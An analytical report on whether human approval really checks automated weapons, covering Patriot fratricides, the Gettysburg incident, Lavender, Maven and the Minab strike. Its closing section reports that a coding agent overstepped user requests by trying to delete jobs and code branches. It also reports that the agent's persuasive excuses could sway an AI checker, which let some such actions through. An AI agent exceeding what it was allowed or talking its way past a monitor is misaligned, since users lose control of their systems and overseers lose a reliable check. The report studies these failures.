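The lesson of the case depends on how the launch happened. If the crew pressed a button to fire, a required approval failed to stop a wrong engagement, and the Army would need to ask why the crew approved it. If a ten-second countdown ran out, the system fired without approval, and requiring it might have saved the aircraft.

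Better records may not exist, at least for the F/A-18. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter who was embedded with the battalion before and during the first part of the invasion, reported in *Blue On Blue* (2004) that none of its electronic data recorders had been working.

### Habit, trust and false tracks

Scholars often cite the shootdowns as examples of automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* counts them among the most tragic consequences of the bias in the military. Hawley also uses the term. In a looser version of this reading, the Patriot crews had got used to pressing the button.

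US Patriot units made only 11 engagements in the 2003 campaign, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Army had up to 40 fire units in the theatre, so most crews never fired. *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, counts 12 engagements because it includes a case in which a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 and the pilot fired at the battery. By either count, there were too few real engagements for anyone to have become habituated to approving them.

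Drills are a more plausible source of habit. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgment, and the British board found that crews had not practised identifying false alarms. In drills where every threat on the screen is real, firing is always right and could become automatic in the way Raskin described for confirmation boxes. This is a guess, because nobody measured it in Patriot crews.

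Both crews noticed their tracks promptly but were wrong to believe them. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, suspected a lack of vigilance instead. He asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be alert at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley's team traced that belief to the Army. Operational tests before the war had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but this information didn't reach the training or the operating procedures. Users still believed the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. In Hawley's view, the crews did what their training and commanders had taught them to do.

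This was a particular kind of automation bias. Unlike Skitka's students, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no gauge that it knew to be right. It had the computer's label, a missing IFF reply that agreed with the label, and instructions to trust the system. The crew's trainers had given it a mistaken belief about how reliable the computer was, and paying closer attention that night would not have corrected that belief.

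However, some crews had already seen the computer go wrong. In the weeks before the invasion, Riggs watched false missile tracks appear repeatedly on his battalion's screens in Kuwait. Some were friendly aircraft, but more often nothing was there. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!", and soldiers told the television crew that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. The company's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks on the system for practice. An internal Army briefing later recorded that a battery in Jordan had had the same problem before the invasion and that units in Kuwait had not heard about it.

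Riggs saw much of this in person, so his account is good evidence that false tracks were common in one battalion. His account of the night the F/A-18 was shot down is weaker, because he had left by then and relied on unnamed sources. At one point he also reports that both aircraft appeared on the screens as ballistic missiles, which contradicts the British findings on the Tornado. There is official evidence of the general problem, though. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, the 32nd Command reported that electronic signals had interfered with one another, which might have contributed to the loss of the F/A-18.

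Crews who see many false alarms can be expected to become reluctant to fire, as drivers and doctors stop responding to unreliable warnings. There are signs that this happened. A soldier in the battery that shot down the first Iraqi missile told Riggs's team he had at first wondered whether it was real. On 2 April, when White's F/A-18 was shot down, a battery about 100 miles south of the one that fired also had a missile symbol on its screen, according to Riggs's sources. The symbol was White's lead aircraft. The battery's officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the second F/A-18 survived. The next day, the battery that had shot down White's plane had 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and had the authority to fire, but its commanders did not trust the system and held back.

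If these reports are right, Patriot crews refused far more wrong engagements than they carried out. Hawley's much-quoted figure of 18% is the share of engagements that were wrong (two out of 11), not the share of errors that crews caught. Riggs mentions hundreds of false tracks. If there were 200 and two led to wrongful launches, 99% of the errors would not have led to a launch. However, some of the tracks probably vanished before anyone had to decide, and after the Tornado was shot down, keeping launchers on standby would have prevented some launches too.

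The F/A-18's track convinced the operators because it was unlike the earlier false ones. According to Riggs's sources, several batteries were tracking it, and the display gave a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery's own position. The operators took this agreement as proof. If, for example, each battery shows a false missile one time in 100 and the errors are independent, two batteries will show one together only one time in 10,000. But *Machine Failing* explains that when Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false ballistic track. Both batteries' reports then had the same cause, so a false track would appear on both almost as often as on one.

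The crews at the three Patriot sites were all looking at the result of one error and, unlike the other officers on duty in Hawaii, had no separate source of information.

An operator could press a tab to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. That check might have helped, but Riggs reports that the missiles had launched before anybody could look.

### More control, and the skill to use it

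The Defense Science Board compared the 41,000 flights that coalition aircraft made during the 30-day campaign with the nine missile engagements, and put the ratio of friendly to enemy at 4,000 to 1, though its figures give about 4,600 to 1. The board judged that a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

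It also estimated that the batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, and the computer mistook one in a million for a missile, it would have produced two false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so about one in five of the missiles it reported to crews would have been false. The real error rate was evidently much higher. No test of ordinary size would find an error as rare as one in a million, so crews could not have learned about it from testing.

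The Board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training. It also wanted repairs to the encrypted IFF, which had performed poorly in many exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

Hawley agreed that operators should make the final decision but doubted that this authority would be enough. He wrote in 2017 that an inadequately trained crew leaves the weapon "a de facto fully automated system". The Defense Department had long required "positive human control" of such weapons, and he had watched officials accept little more than "a warm body" at the controls as meeting that requirement. A crew that cannot tell a good classification from a bad one will approve both, whatever the switch settings.

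As a remedy, he favoured expertise, by which he meant the ability to think critically about an unfamiliar situation. Soldiers need years of hands-on practice with difficult cases to develop it, and the Army makes this harder by moving them between jobs. He was not sure expertise would be enough. After 35 years with the Patriot, he no longer knew what "adequately trained" would mean for someone supervising a nearly autonomous system, because people are so poor at watching for long periods and then suddenly intervening.

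*Machine Failing* is even more sceptical. It argues that experienced operators could not have reduced the risk much, because they would have had very little time or information with which to override the computer. It traces the cause to a development process years earlier, which let soldiers try the software only when it was too late to change the design. This is persuasive for the Tornado, since the Patriot crew lacked the communications and the codes that might have revealed the mistake. It is less persuasive for the F/A-18 if the battery to the south did hold its fire. That battery's crew had the same kind of equipment and a similar false track, and the data they needed were on the screen. They also had more time, because they were further from the supposed target.

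The Army changed the controls by adding a feature called Weapon Safe, which replaced the practice of leaving launchers on standby (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). With Weapon Safe on, the system can't engage a track until an operator explicitly consents to that engagement. Hawley calls this a step back from fully automated operation.

Weapon Safe separates readying the launchers from consenting to fire, and the consent applies to a particular target. Under it, the tactical director's order to bring the launchers to ready would have readied them without allowing them to fire. He would then have had some seconds to check the track's speed. He might still have approved the shot, since he thought the missile was real and three sites agreed.

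The value of Weapon Safe in the Tornado case depends on which account is true. If the crew had already decided to fire, Weapon Safe would have required a decision they had already made. If they had only ten seconds to veto, the battery would have held fire by default in Weapon Safe, and any hesitation would have given the computer time to reclassify the aircraft.

Later evidence supports Hawley's worry about skill. In 2005 and 2006 the Army trained a unit to test new Patriot software, along with a larger command post meant to give operators a fuller picture. Hawley reports that fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. The test shows that better software and a better view were not enough by themselves, but it could not show how a well-prepared crew would have done, because the unit's training had gone badly.

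During the war, after a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that this took the Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get authorisation. According to the Arms Control Association, some of Iraq's short-range missiles left crews roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage them. The Patriots did not fire again in the campaign, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

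### The Red Sea in 2024 and Kuwait in 2026

Air defences have fired on friendly aircraft since the Patriot changes. On 22 December 2024 the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* from strikes in Yemen. Task & Purpose reported that the crew had mistaken them for anti-ship cruise missiles. One aircraft was lost, though both of its crew ejected. The other narrowly escaped. Business Insider reported that the ship also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

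The Navy published its investigation a year later (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025). Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives details that closely resemble those of 2003. Link 16, the network over which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, but the crew wrongly believed that it and the IFF were working properly. Observers on the ship thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the system showed the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

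Nothing in these reports suggests that the ship fired by itself. Investigators treated the shot as a human decision and concluded that it was "wrong when measured across the totality of information available", according to RNA Media's *US Navy Friendly-Fire Shootdown In Red Sea Exposes Deep Strain*. This is a harsher verdict than either Patriot crew received, because it implies that somebody aboard could have known better. RNA Media also reports that the crew was tired and that the ship's combat information centre could not help the captain regain a clear picture.

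CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* contrasts the Army's approach to the Patriot, which it describes as a bias towards the system, with the Navy's approach to Aegis, the combat system on *Gettysburg*. Whatever its merits, the Navy's approach did not protect the two jets from *Gettysburg*'s crew. In both services, the people who could have refused to fire believed the aircraft were missiles.

The attempt to stop the firing was slow as well. A pilot called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and word spread that the ship might be shooting at its own side. Investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times. The power to veto is of little use if the person who holds it needs minutes to be convinced, and the circumstances made it harder to be convinced quickly. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg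 Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts that the strike group had entered the Red Sea only a week before, and that the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group it was fighting, had responded to its first strikes sooner than the crew expected. The ship's captain lost his command in January 2025.

Much less is known about the friendly-fire incident involving three US F-15s in Kuwait in early March 2026. CENTCOM announced on 2 March that the pilots were safe. New Lines' *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* reports that the US and Kuwait both acknowledged friendly fire but gave no details of how it happened, pending an investigation. Press reports of the cause relied on anonymous sources. Those early statements do not establish which mode the weapon was in, what its display showed or whether anyone approved the shots, so they do not support the article's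 suggestion that AI was to blame.

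## What must the person who approves a strike do, and what happens in practice?

Governments that use these weapons generally promise that a person will decide when to use force. Their rules are much less specific about what that person has to know, look at or be able to refuse.

### Rules that a click could satisfy

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version was in force when the war with Iran began in February 2026. It requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. The interface must be understandable to trained operators, display the system's status and give clear procedures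 for switching functions on and off. Training must cover what the automation can and cannot do.

A weapon with a bare "confirm engagement?" prompt could meet nearly all of these requirements. The first concerns what the design allows, and a prompt that waits for an answer allows the operator to use judgment but also to approve a strike without using any. The interface requirement covers the state of the system, such as whether a launcher is ready, but not the evidence that a vehicle has been labeled correctly. "Appropriate care" applies to the individual decision, but the directive has no test for it. The training requirement has more substance. The Patriot crews of 2003 believed that their system would not confuse aircraft with missiles, and an accurate course on its limits would have taught them that it could.

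An approval step also changes how the Pentagon classifies a weapon. If the weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, it counts as semi-autonomous, even when software finds, tracks and ranks possible targets. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the special review by senior officials that many autonomous ones do. A developer can therefore avoid that review by adding an approval step, even if operators approve targets without thinking.

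The 2023 revision did little to change this. Breaking Defense reported that the document grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart for officials and a new working group, but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

Under the Army's stricter Patriot manual, crews may now engage aircraft only in manual mode, where a person decides whether to fire. But according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, crews typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. In 2003 the Patriot crew's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so the rule about aircraft would not have protected it.

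Software that only recommends targets is in a different position, because it isn't a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. CSIS also describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or restricted commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

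The main international negotiations take place in Geneva, under a 1980 treaty that restricts particular conventional weapons. In 2025 an expert group there was discussing a draft that called for "context-appropriate" human judgment and control over weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The draft probably would not cover a weapon that waits for a person's approval, however little thought the person gives it. The group was due to report to a conference of the treaty's members in November 2026.

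In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people. It recommended limits on the rest, including effective human supervision with time to intervene. This supervision requirement comes closer to describing a good check, since a supervisor with ten seconds and no second source of information would hardly count as effective. But it, too, concerns weapons that choose their own targets once activated.

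The British government's 2022 policy also relies on appropriate human involvement, without specifying its form. Involvement can occur during design and testing as well as at the moment of firing, so a careful test programme followed by a careless click might comply. British targeting practice requires more of people than the policy does. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, an opinion article by Summers (2026), describes a legal adviser who answers whether the force could strike a target within international law and a policy adviser who answers whether it should. Agreeing that a label is correct does not answer either question. Even a lawful strike on a commander in a crowded district could lose the force the cooperation of the people who live there.

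The strongest duty to check comes from Article 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. What is feasible depends on the time and information available, so Article 57 requires little checking from a crew facing an incoming missile and a lot from officers planning to hit a building.

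| Rule | Would an unread "yes" satisfy it? |
| --- | --- |
| US directive: the design allows human judgment | Yes, if the prompt leaves time to answer |
| US directive: operators can understand the interface and see the system's status | Yes |
| US directive: operators train on the system's limits | Yes, if the training took place beforehand |
| US directive: operators use appropriate care | Probably not, but nothing defines the standard |
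| Geneva draft (2025): context-appropriate judgment and control | The draft probably doesn't apply |
| Article 57: everything feasible to verify the target | No, if a better check was feasible |

### Blame and the person at the end of the chain

An approver who had no realistic chance of catching an error may still be blamed for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb moral and legal responsibility in a similar way, which protects the system rather than the operator. Her examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, public accounts concentrated on the operators' mistakes, although the machines had shaped what the operators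 could see and do.

The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown fits her description well. The Army's board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, although engineers and commanders had chosen the automatic mode and the training years earlier.

Others reply that commanders have always relied on reports. A general who orders an artillery barrage hasn't seen the target and acts on the judgments of scouts, photo analysts and staff officers. Any of them may be wrong, but armies still hold the general responsible for the order. On this view, a software recommendation is one more report, an officer who signs it accepts responsibility in the usual way, and excusing officers because a machine advised them would give them a reason to stop checking.

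Relying on others doesn't remove responsibility, as the reply says. But a commander can ask a scout how they know, and can learn over time which scouts exaggerate. Software may give a label without reasons, and may give hundreds in a shift. Summers makes the related point that AI reaches a verdict faster than anyone can question it. The comparison with a trusted scout works best when the approver has time to question a label and a source other than the software to check it against.

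The legal doctrine of command responsibility also gives less support to blaming the approver than its name suggests. Strictly, it holds superiors responsible for crimes they knew or should have known their subordinates were committing and failed to prevent or punish. It therefore moves responsibility up the chain of command, whereas Elish's crumple zone moves it down to the operator. The doctrine would fit a commander who sets a pace at which nobody can check targets, but only where the resulting strikes are crimes, and an honest mistake about a target usually isn't one.

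### Lavender

The best-known account of rubber-stamp approval in war concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner site *Local Call*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants early in the war.

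One of the six officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and contributed nothing more than a stamp of approval. Later coverage repeated the 20-second figure most often. The check was whether the target was a man, which an analyst could tell from a voice recording. The armed groups' fighters were men, so a woman's voice meant that the software had made a mistake.

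This check could catch only one kind of error. According to the officers, staff had examined a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were linked to the groups. If that held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, perhaps because they shared a name with a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. Most of them were presumably men and would have passed the check.

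The officers' account points to army policy more than to habituation. Reviewers did look more closely at first and stopped as they came to rely on the software, which sounds like the decline among the app-store students. But the officers also reported that, after the sample, the army approved general use of Lavender's lists and did not require reviewers to examine the raw intelligence behind each name. If this is true, reviewers skipped the check because their superiors had decided it wasn't necessary, and a prompt that held their attention better would have made little difference.

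A large intelligence service had enough staff to replace a token check with a short real one. Checking 37,000 names for twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours. At three minutes each, it would take 1,850 hours, or a little over three weeks for ten analysts working eight hours a day. Verifying someone's identity properly could take much longer than three minutes.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts of how targets were examined could be true, because the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did. But the two accounts contradict each other on whether the software marked individuals as suspects.

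The officers' evidence has weight because all six served in the war and had direct experience of these systems. However, they are anonymous, and their accounts reached the public through one journalist, Abraham. *The Guardian* published the accounts at the same time, but it got them from Abraham, so its article isn't independent confirmation. The figure of 20 seconds is one officer's estimate of their own habits. It shows that at least one reviewer worked this way, but it isn't an average for the force. One of the officers defended the software, saying they trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier.

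### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and rank targets. According to Summers, it ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic.

*Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, an article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, repeats press reports that nearly 2,000 targets were struck in the first four days. That is about 500 a day, or one every three minutes around the clock. The figure is for targets struck, not targets that Maven proposed.

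Whether reviewers had time for a proper check depends on how many of them there were. There appears to be no public figure for that, or for how many proposals they refused. Staff had probably prepared many of the fixed targets before the war, so the time between strikes may be a poor measure of how long anyone spent on each. Reviewers could have checked a list carefully over months even if the strikes took only days.

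Descriptions of the approval steps give almost as little detail. In a video that Palantir released in March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed Maven identifying possible targets and moving them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. KTVZ, a local broadcaster carrying the story, quoted Stanley as saying that staff had previously done this by hand across eight or nine systems. The video is both an official demonstration and a vendor's advertisement. It shows that leaders decide after the software proposes targets, but not whether they discuss those targets at length or simply press a button.

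Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that AI tools sift through data in seconds and that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (Newswav, *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI*). That assurance is probably true, since nobody has produced evidence that the software fired anything by itself, but it would also be true if a person spent only 20 seconds on each target.

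The Pentagon may not know much more itself. US officials had acknowledged using AI in strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024, and Newswav names a civilian, Abdul-Rahman, who died in them. Asked about civilian deaths in Iraq that year, the department said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, an article critical of military AI. A military that doesn't record which targets came from software cannot calculate how often its reviewers catch the software's errors.

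### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The governor of the province put the time at 10:45, an hour after the strikes on Iran began, according to Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school*. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Other counts go up to 175. The research group Bellingcat analysed video and satellite images and identified a US Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the area, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026).

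The first official explanation was leaked in March, when people familiar with a preliminary military inquiry told reporters that officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once been part of the Iranian base next door, which US forces were attacking. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *We Own the Minab Strike* (2026), a post on a political blog, reproduces the report. The sources were anonymous, but their account is more credible because it goes against the military's interest.

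In this account, the error was in the record before anyone approved the strike, so an officer who checked the proposed target against the record would have found a match. Finding the mistake required a source independent of the record, such as a recent satellite image.

Such a source apparently existed. Orenstein (2026), in the legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails*, argued that the site had not been military for a decade and that its civilian character was visible and verifiable. He concluded that approving the strike without current, verified intelligence breached Article 57 in its own right, whatever the officers believed. He was writing less than a month after the strike and without access to the military's files. His argument is still strong on feasibility, because the building could not move and nobody inside was about to shoot. The planners had much longer to decide than the Patriot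 crew that faced the Tornado, which had perhaps a minute.

The evidence that AI played a part is weaker. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports second-hand on a Bloomberg investigation based on people involved in the internal review. On this account, military records still labelled the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Maven then recommended it among the sites to attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff reportedly placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. The software had also cut the time needed to compile proposed target lists from hours to minutes.

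If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven passed on a human error. Officers working by hand from the same record could have made the same mistake, so the strike isn't evidence that the software misread anything. But Maven could still have mattered in two ways.

First, a recommendation can look like independent evidence. An officer who saw a record labelling the site as military and a system recommending it as a target might have counted them as two pieces of evidence, although the recommendation was based on the record. The Patriot operators made the same mistake in 2003, when they treated the agreement of several radars as proof. Second, a staff that works faster meets more bad records. Suppose one record in 500 is dangerously out of date. A staff that works through 50 targets a day would meet such a record about once every ten days, and a staff that works through 500 would meet one every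 day. The faster staff would have to catch a larger share of the errors to keep the daily harm the same.

Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts. Common Dreams, a left-wing outlet hostile to the administration, accuses Hegseth of dismantling such work. These specialists might have helped more than another officer in the approval chain because, like the second warning officer in Hawaii, they would have been looking at something different, namely who lived and worked near the target.

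Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings in a database that the intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story, but it attributes the report to CNN. If the report is accurate, somebody dismissed a warning about the fault that led to the strike. If nearly all the records carried the warning, commanders may have learned to ignore it, as doctors learn to ignore allergy alerts, but if only a few did, overriding it was a much more deliberate choice.

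David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting and a person had made the final decision. EconoTimes notes that this was his own assessment. Few people dispute it, but it leaves open what the person looked at before deciding.

The official findings could settle much of this. The Pentagon began an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the results in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to hold the findings back until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had announced no release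 date by 23 October. President Trump had said he hadn't read the report and didn't think the United States was responsible, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press story.

So far, Minab has not produced a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense. The administration had not accepted blame by July, and the public accounts don't name an officer who approved the strike. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of directing an attack against a civilian object. A trial would have to establish who decided and what they knew, which would also show whether the approval was a real check.

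### The September hearing and the case for speed

At a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. They were concerned that the software could propose targets faster than people could verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times).

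The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) gave this argument a prominent platform but did not test it against opposing views. The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and a university ethics centre. None came from the Pentagon or from a company that builds targeting software. The experiments with pilots and radiologists are better evidence for the witnesses' conclusion than the hearing is.

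The military argues that the side that observes, decides and acts first has the advantage. Cooper spoke of making decisions "faster than the enemy can react". Hegseth told senators in the spring that AI gives an advantage in "targeting cycles" (Lee 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). Both were defending a programme that they run. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group with less at stake, calls for attention to the risks but accepts in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that AI handles information at a speed and scale no human team can match. Joseph Votel, another retired head of Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favoured using AI in selecting targets for this reason.

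Slow human decisions can also be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for keeping human judgment, and he opens with a mistake his Ranger platoon made without Maven, during a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. A fair comparison would need the error rates of people with and without the software on similar targets, and neither rate is public.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished in comments to Task & Purpose between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Most of the rules above depend on a distinction like this. But if officers approve the software's proposals without reading them, the software is choosing the targets, even though neither the rules nor the equipment has changed.

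The case for speed depends heavily on the target. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021), who come from a defence contractor, wrote about hypersonic weapons, where time is shortest. They still preferred management by consent, because it keeps the operator engaged, except when there is almost no time left. An incoming missile meets that exception and a mobile launcher about to drive away may come close, but a building that has stood in the same place for ten years does not.

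Planners of a surprise attack have a reason to hit many buildings in the first hour, before the other side can empty them. But they can check each site in the weeks beforehand, when they can easily take fresh photographs.

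## What changes when approval is given in a conversation?

Besides the Maven workflow, Palantir has demonstrated software for targeting through a chat, and the Pentagon has offered prizes for software that takes spoken orders for whole groups of drones. An operator of such software would approve an attack by typing or saying "yes".

### Weapons that take orders in ordinary language

In a 2023 Palantir video, an operator asks a chatbot for three possible ways to attack an enemy tank. The software offers an F-16, long-range artillery or troops with Javelin missiles, and the operator uses it to send the options up the chain of command. Vice wrote that the operator seemed to do little more than ask the chatbot what to do and approve the answer.

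The commander picks one of three options, all of which are ways of destroying the tank. Picking one sounds like more of a decision than answering "yes" or "no", but the list gives nobody a reason to ask whether the target is a tank or whose it is. A sales video is weak evidence of how a military staff would use the software.

NDTV, summarising a Wired report on Palantir's demonstrations, describes an exchange that leaves more room for judgment. The software, which can run on language models such as Claude, alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity. The analyst asks which unit might be involved, and the chatbot suggests an armoured battalion. The operator can then have a drone collect more images before asking for courses of action.

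Software in the Pentagon's contest would carry out orders as well as draft plans. Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a $100 million prize on 13 January for an "orchestrator" to translate a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution". The unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, runs the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. US commanders don't have enough soldiers to assign one to fly each drone, as Ukrainian units do, according to Defense One (2026). The Pentagon also wants any service member to be able to give the orders in plain English, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*.

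The contest's stated goal is to turn a commander's intent into machine action, and it doesn't mention anyone approving the software's interpretation of that intent. DroneDJ (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that several people familiar with the contest considered it critical to limit generative AI to translation and keep humans "firmly in the loop". But translation includes matching "the north road" to a road on a map, and an error there would send the drones to the wrong place.

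Elon Musk's companies entered the contest, which was due to last six months, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). These accounts don't show what an entrant's software displays before an attack or what it accepts as approval, so anyone who wants to know how conversational approval is likely to work has to reason from examples such as the two launchers and from other fields that keep better records.

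### What a typed "yes" approves

In the launcher exchange, the software answers the operator's order with a plan and the question "confirm engagement?" A designer writes the text of an ordinary dialog box in advance, but a conversational interface composes its own description of the plan. If it has matched the order to the wrong road, its description may still read "two launchers on the north road, two drones, impact in four minutes". The wording agrees with the order, so comparing the two does not reveal the error.

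Anthropic's engineers dealt with a similar problem in Claude Code, a coding agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic checker, a second AI model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. The engineers hid the agent's messages from the checker because the agent could produce persuasive excuses, for example that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. They also hid the results of the agent's commands. The checker did worse when it saw both, on a test set of real cases in which the agent had gone too far. The engineers think this is partly because a shorter record gives the agent's framing less chance to influence the checker.

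The engineers also tried showing the checker only the agent's commands, without the user's requests. The checker let even fewer dangerous actions through, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The best compromise was to show it both the user's requests and what the agent was about to do. A person in a chat mostly sees the agent's own account of what it is doing, which the engineers had removed. Their evidence concerns a model, but people can also be persuaded by a well-written reason.

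A single "yes" can also cover many separate acts. The launcher plan chooses two vehicles, gives each one a drone, sets a time and may take one of the drones away from guarding a convoy. If a plan has six parts and each independently has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. An operator who says "no" because one part is wrong also rejects the five good ones.

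The software may also misjudge what a "yes" covers. Anthropic lists incidents in which its agent went beyond a request. One user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Another asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete copies of the code from a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine.

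The checker made this mistake too. It let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the engineers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. If a third launcher drives onto the north road a minute after the first strike, the software has to work out whether the earlier "yes" covers it, a question that doesn't arise with a control that approves one marked target.

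Small approvals can also add up to something the operator would have refused. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) names this problem in its title. An operator might agree to move a drone north, then to hand over its escort duty, then to engage, without ever deciding to leave the convoy unguarded.

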